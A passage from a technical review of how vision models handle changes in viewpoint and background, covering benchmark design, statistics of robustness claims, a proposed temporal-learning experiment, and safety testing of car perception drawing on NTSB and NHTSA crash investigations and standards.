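ARGUS has to fill in less unseen content than FoCAL because its second camera captures some of what the first one misses. But it needs the exact positions of both cameras, which Sathua and colleagues obtained using printed markers. They also used the same scene for training and testing, so their results don't measure robustness to context shift.

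### Labels, cost and lost information

The routes have different requirements and address different failures. In the table, "evidence" means a direct test of recognition or robot control under the shift.

| Route | Labels | Main cost | Shifts with evidence of a gain | Information at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training on video | None in the loss, but often used to select videos | Training | Viewpoint, some corruptions | Pose and movement |
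| More and more varied photographs | Depends on the method | Collecting images and training | Pose and background, modestly | Depends on the training goal |
| FoCAL | A few, to tune the energy | 0.5 to 13 seconds per picture | Rotation, viewpoint, colour, contrast | Unseen parts, which a generator invents |
| VIEWPACT | Poses, mostly from a simulator | Building simulated scenes | Camera position | Details unrelated to the pose or the action |
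| ARGUS | None beyond the demonstrations | Two calibrated cameras and a 3D model in use | Camera position | Anything neither camera sees |

These results come from different tasks, so we can't tell from them which approach is best overall. For a robot whose camera may move, there is much stronger evidence for the geometric methods than for temporal learning, because researchers tested the geometric methods on exactly that failure. A designer who knows which change to expect can usually target it directly.

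Temporal learning is more attractive when nobody can list the relevant changes in advance. It can learn whatever variation the video contains, needs no simulator, and doesn't slow down image recognition. A robot could record suitable video where it will work, although the video may still lack rare and dangerous changes.

Context shift remains difficult for all of them. FoCAL's viewpoint experiments removed the background by cutting the object out first, but that requires an accurate outline of an object the system hasn't yet recognized. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced the background gap by showing training objects against many backgrounds. Video can provide the same variety, but only if it shows the same object in several places.

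## How should a claim of greater robustness be tested?

VITO lost less accuracy than a supervised network on corrupted photographs, but it also started from a lower accuracy, and the experiments did not show that its robustness came from temporal learning. Better tests could address both problems. They would need to use the kind of shift the claim is about, separate robustness from general accuracy, and compare models that differ only in how they learned.

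### What each kind of test can show

Natural test sets consist of unaltered photographs. ObjectNet, for example, shows objects from many viewpoints, in many rotations and against many backgrounds, and 113 of its 313 categories overlap with ImageNet's. A model that does well on it can handle realistic combinations of changes. But *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) points out that ObjectNet offers no way to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. If a model misnames a mug lying on its side in a bathroom, nobody can tell whether the rotation or the background caused the error.

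ImageNet-A has a different problem, because its creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. VITO and DINO both scored about 5% on ImageNet-A, in the range where scores barely rise with ImageNet accuracy, so the test could hardly have separated them.

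Controlled renderings can identify the cause of an error. MAPS contains 2,618 3D models from 560 ImageNet categories and a program that varies nine factors independently. Four describe the camera's position and tilt, three the light, and two the colour of a plain background. For each object in 100 of the categories, Galella and colleagues rendered 5,000 combinations and ran 20 networks on them. For every picture they computed

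margin = score of the correct category − highest score of any other category

which is positive when the network is right. They then fitted an equation that predicts the margin from the nine factors. The camera's distance and elevation were among the three strongest predictors for every network. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate but differed markedly in their sensitivity to the background's colour saturation and the brightness of the light, a difference that accuracy alone would have hidden.

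The ranking of factors depends partly on how far the experimenters varied each one. The camera's distance ranged from 1 to 8 units, and a narrower range would have made distance seem less important. Galella and colleagues also state that MAPS isn't meant to measure absolute robustness in deployment. All 20 networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, but the MAPS images could also be used to test encoders trained on video.

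MAPS can't test context shift because its backgrounds are plain colours. *ContextShift* and the ImageNet-9 test that Schaumlöffel and colleagues used do test it, by swapping backgrounds. A swap doesn't change the object's pixels, so any loss of accuracy should be due to the new background. But cutting out an object can leave visible edges and mismatched lighting. A useful control is to move a mug from one kitchen to another. If accuracy falls as much as it does when the mug is moved to a bathroom, the loss is due to the cutting.

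Corruptions such as fog and blur are easy to apply and repeat exactly, but success on them is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of shift. Taori and colleagues compared robustness to corruptions with robustness on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set. Across models trained with special robustness methods or extra data, the correlation was only 0.24, and for robustness to adversarial attacks it was −0.05. VITO's results on corruptions therefore give little reason to expect it to do well in unfamiliar places.

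Relying on a single test is risky for video-trained models too. *SEVERE++* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 methods for learning from video in more than 1,100 experiments, and no method did consistently well. Transformers trained only on video did better on unfamiliar kinds of footage, while older convolutional networks were better at telling similar actions apart.

Averages within a test can also hide failures. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* found that DINOv3 was generally the best encoder across changes of viewpoint, but among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme views. One remedy is to report results for the worst condition alongside the average, as *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) does for models tested on data from later years than their training data.

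### The worst nearby frame

Neighbouring video frames test whether a model gives the same object the same label from one moment to the next. The metric in the VITO comparison comes from Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues, in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They built two test sets from existing video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, as follows:

1. Pick one frame at random from each video as the anchor.
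2. Take the ten frames before it and the ten after it, about 0.3 seconds in each direction.
3. Have people remove frames that have the wrong label or look noticeably different from the anchor.
4. Count the object as recognized only if the model is right on the worst of the remaining frames, which means on all of them.

If the model is right on 19 of a mug's 20 remaining frames, its average accuracy on them is 95%, but the mug counts as a failure.

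The median drop from accuracy on the anchors alone was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The human review reduced a ResNet-152's drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust only from 16.2 to 14.6 points, so dissimilar frames explain little of it. Video compression doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since the drop was still at least 10 points whichever type of compressed frame the researchers left out.

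Training on video frames made predictions more stable on only one of the two test sets. When Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on labelled frames from the matching video collection, the accuracy drop on YTBB-Robust shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, accuracy on the anchors rose from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop stayed at about 15 points. VITO was also more accurate than DINO on ImageNet-Vid-Robust but had almost the same drop. CLIP's accuracy on that test fell much less, from 95.3% to 89.2%.

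The metric gets stricter as the number of frames grows. If a model were right on 98% of frames and its errors were independent, it would be right on all 20 frames only 67% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the effect is smaller, but scores are comparable only when the number and spacing of frames are the same. The reviewers removed frames in which the scene had changed a lot, so the test covers only small changes. A model could pass it and still fail on a larger change, such as someone turning the mug around.

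A smaller drop in accuracy isn't always an improvement, because the model may be less accurate overall. Shankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 to minimize its error on the worst nearby frame. The drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust shrank to 6.4 points, but accuracy was only 36.2% on the anchors and 29.8% on the worst frames, both far below the original network's.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

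Taori and colleagues designed effective robustness to separate the two. They plot many standard models by their clean accuracy and their accuracy under a shift, then fit a line through the points. The line gives a baseline β, the accuracy under the shift that one would expect from a standard model with a given clean accuracy. For a new model,

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(clean accuracy)

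They fit the line after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as a rise from 50% to 68%.

In the following made-up example, A and B are standard models on the line, and C and D are versions of A, each trained with a different robustness method.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the shift | Baseline β | Robustness gap | Effective robustness |
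|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 50% | 20 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 62% | 62% | 18 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 55% | 50% | 15 | +5 |
| D | 60% | 48% | 40% | 12 | +8 |

B is 12 points more accurate than A under the shift and has a smaller robustness gap, but its effective robustness is zero because any standard model with the same clean accuracy would do as well under the shift. C has positive effective robustness. D has the smallest robustness gap and the highest effective robustness, but it is a poor choice because it is the least accurate of the four under the shift.

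To rule out cases like D, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy under the shift of the same model without the robustness method. It is +5 for C and −2 for D. A useful method should score above zero on both measures. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust but an average relative robustness of −8.5. VITO's results on severe corruptions also resemble D's more than C's, because its smaller drop didn't make it more accurate than the supervised network.

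Effective robustness is harder to interpret when models learned from different data. The baseline usually uses ImageNet as the clean test, but ImageNet isn't the clean condition for an encoder trained on video frames. Such an encoder could seem robust on a video test without generalizing to anything unfamiliar. This could also explain VITO's lead.

A comparison of training methods is hard to interpret unless every method uses the same images, because the training data can also affect robustness. In tests by Taori and colleagues, the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied datasets. Even that didn't always work. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, for example, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

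### Mild and severe shifts

A model can be robust to a mild shift and fail under a slightly stronger one. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of random noise to MNIST digits, trained networks on clean digits and the mildest level, and tested them on all the others. The networks that did best at level 4 lost more than 10 points on average at level 5.

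Comparing models at only one level can be misleading. At level 4, a ResNet-50 scored 97.4% with ordinary training and 97.8% with a method called spectral decoupling. At level 6, it scored 54.8% with ordinary training and 76.5% with spectral decoupling, a difference of 21.7 points.

Robustness to severe shifts doesn't guarantee robustness to mild ones. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also did well on mildly noisy digits. But training on upright and strongly rotated digits sometimes made networks worse at mild rotations than training on upright digits alone.

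Large pretrained models can be fragile in the same way. On clean digits, a linear probe on CLIP matched a network trained from scratch, but it fell more than 40 points behind at the mildest level of noise. Li and colleagues suspect that such noise was rare in CLIP's training images. These results come from small, simple images and models from 2023 or earlier, so the drops may differ in size for current systems. Researchers should still measure accuracy at several levels of a shift and report the whole curve. For viewpoint, that could mean a test at every 10 or 15 degrees of rotation. Backgrounds have no natural scale, so a test needs a wide variety of them.

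### How much independent evidence is there?

A video test can contain a huge number of images and still provide little evidence. If a model recognizes a mug in one frame, it will probably recognize the mug in the next, so the second frame adds little information.

The two test sets built by Shankar and colleagues contain 57,897 images in 3,139 sets of similar frames. For a model with accuracy p tested on n independent items, the standard error is

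√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.24 / 57,897), or 0.2 percentage points, if all 57,897 images are treated as independent, and √(0.24 / 3,139), or about 0.9 points, if each of the 3,139 sets is treated as one item. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the margin grows from about 0.4 points to 1.7.

The correct figure for average accuracy over frames lies between these extremes. With m frames per set and a correlation r between the results for two frames in the same set, the standard error grows by a factor of about

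√( 1 + (m − 1) r )

Here m is about 18. If r were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, three times the naive figure. Worst-frame accuracy doesn't require an estimate of r, because each set produces one result, right or wrong. Shankar and colleagues report confidence intervals that match the number of anchors, so they avoided this mistake.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust alone has 1,109 anchors, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at 60% accuracy. The 0.2-point difference between VITO's drop and DINO's is far too small to show that either model is more robust. Because both models are tested on the same sets, the analysis can use the difference between them on each set, which can make the comparison more precise than their separate standard errors would imply.

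Similarly, Alcorn and colleagues could render 30 objects in as many poses as they liked, but a conclusion about objects in general would still rest on 30 objects. The lowest failure rate a test can rule out also depends on the number of independent cases.

Training introduces a separate kind of uncertainty that more test images can't remove. Networks start from random weights and process images in random order, both determined by a number called the seed, so two runs of the same method give different networks. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different seeds. After removing the noise due to the limited number of test images, he estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings.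 The seed can therefore matter much more in tests of robustness than in tests of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Three seeds are often too few to tell whether two models differ in robustness. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares versions of a recognition system on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions such as paintings and sculptures. Two versions differed by an average of 0.1 points over three seeds, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +0.8, so the paper correctly does not conclude that they perform equally well.

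### An experiment to isolate temporal learning

To test whether learning from time improves robustness, researchers could train several encoders on the same frames and vary only which frames form positive pairs. Purushwalkam and Gupta compared single frames with pairs of frames from the same videos, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues made a similar comparison with tests on new viewpoints and backgrounds. Neither study included shuffled pairs, which are needed to separate the effect of closeness in time from the effect of using two frames from one video.

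Take two neighbouring frames, a and b, and two more, c and d, from several minutes later in the same recording. The program makes two altered copies of each, a1 and a2 and so on, with the same random crops and colour changes in every version of the experiment. It then forms four positive pairs from these eight images:

| Version | Positive pairs |
|---|---|
| Same frame | a1–a2, b1–b2, c1–c2, d1–d2 |
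| True neighbour | a1–b2, b1–a2, c1–d2, d1–c2 |
| Shuffled neighbour | a1–d2, b1–c2, c1–b2, d1–a2 |

All three versions process the same images the same number of times, so they use the same amount of computation. Negatives should come only from other videos. Otherwise the same-frame version would push a and b apart, which would put it at an unfair disadvantage.

Shuffled pairs can be too similar to true pairs to make a useful comparison. *Learning Fine-grained View-Invariant Representations from Unpaired Ego-Exo Videos via Temporal Alignment* (2023) used shuffled videos as examples of the wrong order, but found that they often still seemed to show an egg breaking in the right order because so many frames looked alike. Similarly, in a short clip of a mug, a shuffled neighbour would be almost as good as a true one. The experiment therefore needs long recordings, and the frames in each shuffled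 pair must be further apart than the widest temporal window.

Shuffled pairs from a long recording will often show different objects, and training on them may damage the encoder. An encoder trained on true neighbours therefore has to outperform both the shuffled version and the same-frame version, which has no mismatched pairs.

The researchers should repeat the true-neighbour version with several temporal windows, such as 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 15 seconds. If temporal continuity causes the benefit, accuracy on new viewpoints should rise as longer windows include larger turns of the mug, then fall as more pairs show different objects. A benefit that didn't depend on the window would need another explanation.

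For the test, the researchers would film objects that don't appear in the training videos, each from many angles and in several places. They would train a linear probe on some of the angles and places and test it on four combinations:

- familiar angles and familiar places, which gives clean accuracy
- new angles in familiar places
- familiar angles in new places
- new angles in new places

Changes in viewing angle and changes in place need to be scored separately, because temporal pairs may make a model more robust to the first and less robust to the second. A combined score could show no change even if both effects were large. Researchers should also run every version with both whole frames and object-sized crops, since cropping affected how temporal pairs performed on new backgrounds in the study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues.

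The researchers should also give each version the same number of tuning attempts, and choose settings by clean accuracy on separate images, never by accuracy on the shifted tests. If the versions differ in clean accuracy, the researchers can test each encoder at several points during training. The same-frame version's results would then provide a baseline like the one Taori and colleagues use, but for encoders trained on the same data.

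The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between seeds. In the study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, accuracy on new backgrounds rose and fell by about four points as the window changed, so a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds is plausible. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions would then be about 2.9 points with five seeds per version and about 1.9 with ten. Five seeds could confirm a gain as large as the 10 points that temporal pairs added on new viewpoints, but not a gain of one or two points on new backgrounds.

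The experiment needs 60 training runs, because each of its six conditions (four windows, one same-frame version and one shuffled version) is run with two kinds of crop and five seeds. If each run takes 144 to 224 GPU-hours, as Englert and Dubbelman's did, the total is about 8,600 to 13,400 GPU-hours, which is less than it took to train a single original DINOv2 model.

If training on true neighbours did better than both alternatives on new angles, the gain would come from temporal learning. If shuffled neighbours did just as well, the gain would come from knowing that two frames belong to the same video, not from their closeness in time. If true neighbours helped with new angles but lowered accuracy in new places, a designer would have to decide which shift the system is more likely to face.

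## What must a test show before a vision model is used where errors can injure people?

An experiment can show that one training method is more robust than another without showing that either is safe enough for a car. Suppose a car maker tests a pedestrian detector on 100,000 pictures of people, 50 of whom are lying in the road at night. A new version detects 97% of the people, up from 95%. It could still miss all 50 people lying in the road, because that would lower the detection rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The detection rate also gives the same weight to missing someone on a distant pavement as to missing someone in the car's path.

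Safety engineers first work out which errors by a car's vision model could injure someone, then test for those errors in the conditions where the car will drive.

### A car that did well in the usual tests

In two fatal crashes in early 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, a model that had done well in standard tests, drove into stationary vehicles on a US highway at night without braking. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed with the driver's hands off the wheel, though the driver must still watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in March 2026. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last two seconds before the crash in Philadelphia:

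- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar data showed a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. At 2.0 seconds the Ford was about 64 metres from the nearest stopped car and had not detected it.
- At 0.4 seconds, the system detected the stopped car, now 15 metres ahead. The camera had registered no threat, so the detection probably came from the radar.
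- In the last 0.2 seconds, the system requested a collision warning, too late for any driver to react.

The system never requested emergency braking, because it had too little confidence that the stopped car was a threat. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

Three organisations had tested the Ford model's emergency braking against a stopped car, the two American ones at up to 25 mph and the European one at up to about 50 mph. The Ford that crashed in Philadelphia was travelling at 72 mph, and the one that crashed in San Antonio at 75 mph. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was probably beyond what the system could handle.

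The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was about 27 mph over the limit. The NTSB listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause only in the San Antonio crash. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) quotes Ford's reply that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That reply is compatible with the NTSB's account, because a system can work as designed and still fail to detect a stopped car.

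Ford designed the Mach-E's cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary cars, and braking suddenly for a bridge is also dangerous. A more robust vision model wouldn't have changed that rule, although it might have given Ford less reason to adopt it.

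### From a hazard to a test

For example, a car driving at night must not run over a person lying in its lane. Its designers first state the operating conditions, which are the places, weather and speeds in which they claim the car meets this requirement. They might choose lit and unlit roads, dry or wet, without fog, at up to 45 mph.

These conditions determine how far away the car must detect the person. In its own estimates of braking distance, the NTSB assumes that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. For speed v and deceleration a, that gives roughly

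braking distance = 0.2v + v² / 2a

At 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, a car needs about 25 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road and 45 metres on a wet road with about half the grip. If the system waits for half a second of consistent detections before braking, the car travels another 10 metres, so on the wet road the camera has to detect a person from 55 metres away. If it can't do that on unlit roads, the designers can lower the permitted speed there.

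The limits of different functions also have to be compatible. The Mach-E's emergency braking responds to pedestrians only up to 50 mph, but hands-free driving works up to 80 mph. Hands-free driving is available only on highways where pedestrians are rare, but one of the people at the scene in Philadelphia was standing outside his car.

Next, the designers list the errors that could hurt someone.

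| Error | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't detect the person | The car hits them at full speed |
| It detects them at 20 metres instead of 55 | The car brakes but still hits them |
| It labels them as a bag or a shadow | The car drives on |
| It loses them for several frames | The car brakes late or releases the brakes |
| It places them in the wrong lane | The car steers or brakes wrongly |
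| It labels a shadow as a person | The car brakes suddenly and the car behind hits it |

A recognition benchmark usually covers only some of these errors. Reducing one kind can also increase another. A system that brakes on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but brake for more shadows, so a test has to report both kinds of error at the same setting.

The test must then include rare combinations of conditions. Suppose it covers three postures, four directions in which the body can lie, three lighting levels, dark or pale clothes, a dry or wet road, and a person in full view or half hidden. That makes 288 combinations. Varying one factor at a time takes far fewer tests but can miss the dangerous cases, because difficulties can multiply, as Abbas and Deny found. Three difficulties that each reduce a detector's success rate to 90% might together reduce it to 73%.

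A fallen pedestrian also combines a viewpoint shift with a context shift. Most pictures of people lying down probably show them on beds, sofas or beaches. An encoder that associates the posture with those places could do well when tested separately on people lying down and on dark roads, but fail on a person lying on a dark road.

Reporting the worst groups is difficult because some will score badly by chance. If the true detection rate were 95% in all 288 combinations and the testers ran 20 tests of each, about five combinations would score 80% or less. The testers should therefore retest the worst combinations with new people and new roads, and worry about those that fail again.

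### Changes that should alter the answer

Most robustness tests change something irrelevant, such as a person's clothes, and check that the answer stays the same. A model that also ignores relevant changes can pass them. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that deep networks are too sensitive to some irrelevant changes and too invariant to many relevant ones. For almost any MNIST digit or ImageNet photograph, the researchers could alter the content that defines the image's class without changing the network's internal activations.

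They trace this partly to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. It rewards a network for giving the right label, so once one cue predicts the label well in the training images, using other cues does little to lower the loss.

Training for robustness can make a classifier more likely to miss changes that matter. Developers often defend a classifier against attackers by training it to give the same answer after any small enough change to the pixels. But some small changes alter what the picture shows, as when a few extra strokes turn a 3 into an 8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the correct label but not the prediction.

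Learning from video carries a similar risk, because a slowness objective can discard the heading of a car that turns a corner during a clip. For a driver, the most important thing about a car ahead can be whether it faces towards them or away. Altering training images can also discard useful information. For example, a common alteration flips pictures left to right, which turns an arrow pointing left into one pointing right, and training then teaches the encoder to represent both arrows the same way.

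A safety test therefore needs changes that alter the correct answer as well as changes that don't. Testers should show the model pairs of images with different correct answers, and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both images right. If each pair contains a left arrow and a right arrow, a model that always answers "left" gets 50% of the images right but none of the pairs. To test whether a model recognizes a fallen pedestrian in the road, one image might show a person lying in the lane and the other the same person lying on the grass beside it. Another pair could show a human figure painted on the road and a real person in the same place.

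### How many encounters without a failure?

Suppose the car stops for the fallen person in every one of n independent tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure (−ln 0.05 is 2.996, or about 3, which is multiplied by 10,000). If they observe one failure, they need about 47,000 encounters in total. They also have to choose the number of encounters in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

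The sample size is the number of encounters, not the number of video frames, because neighbouring frames aren't independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 150 frames of the same person during a five-second approach, so 30,000 frames come from only 200 encounters. Even with no failures, 200 encounters support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

The encounters also have to be representative. Thirty thousand runs at one dummy on one test track would provide little evidence of how the model handles people in dark coats on wet roads. Applying the bound separately to each of the 288 combinations would take 8.6 million encounters, which is too many to stage. Simulation can supply that many, but the argument then depends on whether the simulated failures match real ones, which the testers have to check with a smaller set of real tests.

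How low the failure rate must be depends on how often the hazard occurs. If a fleet of cars met 500 people lying in the road each year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean an average of one failure every 20 years, and a rate of 1 in 100 would mean five a year.

### Testing the whole system

Using several sensors can make the required rate easier to reach. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 fallen person in 100, and their misses are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something will miss 1 person in 10,000, but one that brakes only when both do will miss about 2 in 100, which is worse than using either sensor alone.

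The Mach-E's emergency braking needed high confidence from the combined camera and radar data, and the NTSB suggests that the radar signal alone may not have been enough. Requiring the sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes misses more common. The assumption that the sensors fail independently also needs evidence. Darkness doesn't affect radar as it does a camera, but a low, motionless body could be hard for both to detect.

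The test should therefore measure what the car does, including its tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. The useful result is the speed at which the car hits the dummy, if it hits it at all. Late braking can still matter a great deal. The NTSB calculates that braking which would just stop a car from 62 mph would slow one travelling at 74 mph to about 39 mph before impact. In rear-end collisions, this cuts the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. (A person lying in the road has no car around them, so those figures don't apply to pedestrians.)

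In a car with partial automation, the driver is expected to take over when the system fails. BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking and gives a warning after five seconds of looking away. The San Antonio driver received two warnings in the last 30 seconds before the crash, but a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the timer. He looked ahead for only about one of the last five seconds. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone.

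Even attentive people often miss rare events. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), whose laboratory work the NTSB cites, found that people given a brief view of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one. Because drivers get used to nothing going wrong, a more reliable vision model could make them a less reliable fallback, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

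### Recognising when conditions are outside the stated range

A car that meets its requirements in clear weather will eventually enter fog, so it must also detect when it has left its operating conditions. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, does this adequately.

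NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system didn't recognise common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA has not found a defect, but in March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. That analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

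NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, could serve as a template for stating operating conditions. NHTSA asks for the maximum distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. Those delays matter because a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres a second. If the system took three seconds to recognise fog and the driver took two more to react, the car would travel 100 metres in that time.

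Invariance can make this monitoring harder. An encoder that has learned to ignore fog may recognise cars better in light fog, but a monitor that receives only the encoder's representation may be unable to detect the fog. The monitor might need the original image, an equivariant representation or a separate sensor.

Monitoring also depends on records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported. The NTSB couldn't establish when the car ahead of the Ford in Philadelphia changed lanes, because the BlueCruise module stored only two seconds of data. The NTSB recommends that NHTSA require cars with partial automation to record how these systems behave before a crash.

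### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The cause may be a gap in the specification, a limit of the sensors or algorithms, or foreseeable misuse by the driver. For example, a car may not brake for a fallen person because its training data included none. Developers identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, and gather evidence that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough. They continue to watch for new hazardous scenarios after the car goes on sale. The standard doesn't set one failure rate for every function, so developers have to justify their own target.

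ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to AI components in vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI component, checks that the data are complete and of good quality, design measures that limit the effects of errors, and an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the fallen pedestrian, the developers would have to specify which postures and lighting conditions the training and test data must contain, and show that the data contain them. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

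Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must state their systems' accuracy levels and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example by having backups, and resist attacks such as adversarial examples.

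Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules, and the European Commission must take requirements like Article 15 into account when it updates those rules. The article does apply directly to some other uses of vision, such as safety components in road traffic management systems. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for such listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

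A new US braking standard is much more concrete. According to the NTSB, it requires most new light vehicles, by September 2029, to stop without hitting a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 62 mph and to avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph, including in the dark. Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking only has to activate, and any amount of braking is enough. Both Fords were in that range, so the standard would have required their brakes to engage but not to prevent the crashes. Passing the test wouldn't show that a car can detect a fallen person unless the test includes one.

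### Does robustness research improve safety or just capability?

A model trained with more data and computation often does better on robustness tests as well as on everything else. *Safetywashing* (2024) found, across dozens of models, that many AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities and training computation. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposes counting work as safety research only if experiments can separate its goals from general progress in capabilities.

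A better score for robustness to distribution shift may not mean fewer of the errors that injure people. Effective robustness, for example, corrects for clean accuracy but still averages over many kinds of error, so it can rise even if the model gets no better at detecting people lying in the road.

If a larger training set makes a car stop for more fallen people, the car is safer, even if the gain comes from general capability. But if companies will collect that training set anyway, because it also improves their products, a researcher who wants to reduce harm may do more good by working on something else.

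*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a questionnaire about existential risk, which is harm on a much larger scale than a car crash, but several of its questions apply here. Researchers have to name the hazards their work would reduce and say whether their findings are highly sensitive to the settings they chose. This sensitivity is somewhat of a concern for video training, because accuracy on new backgrounds varied a lot with the temporal window in the study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues.

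The questionnaire also asks whether an approach sacrifices much general capability or economic value, since companies under competitive pressure may drop a safety method that makes their product worse. A robustness method that also improves capability has an advantage on this question, but the same overlap makes it harder to count as safety research by the standard of *Safetywashing*. A method that companies would adopt willingly but not develop on their own would satisfy both concerns. One that improves detection in rare, dangerous conditions might qualify, because such improvements barely raise scores on ordinary benchmarks.

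The most useful evidence comes from cars on the road. The NTSB cites research showing that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. But Cicchino (2024) found that partially automated cars from two manufacturers did not crash less often than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so current systems may do better. Emergency braking and hands-free driving can use the same cameras and much the same recognition software. Designers can use a more robust vision model to stop the car sooner or to let the driver look away for longer, and the model's benchmark score is the same in both cases.
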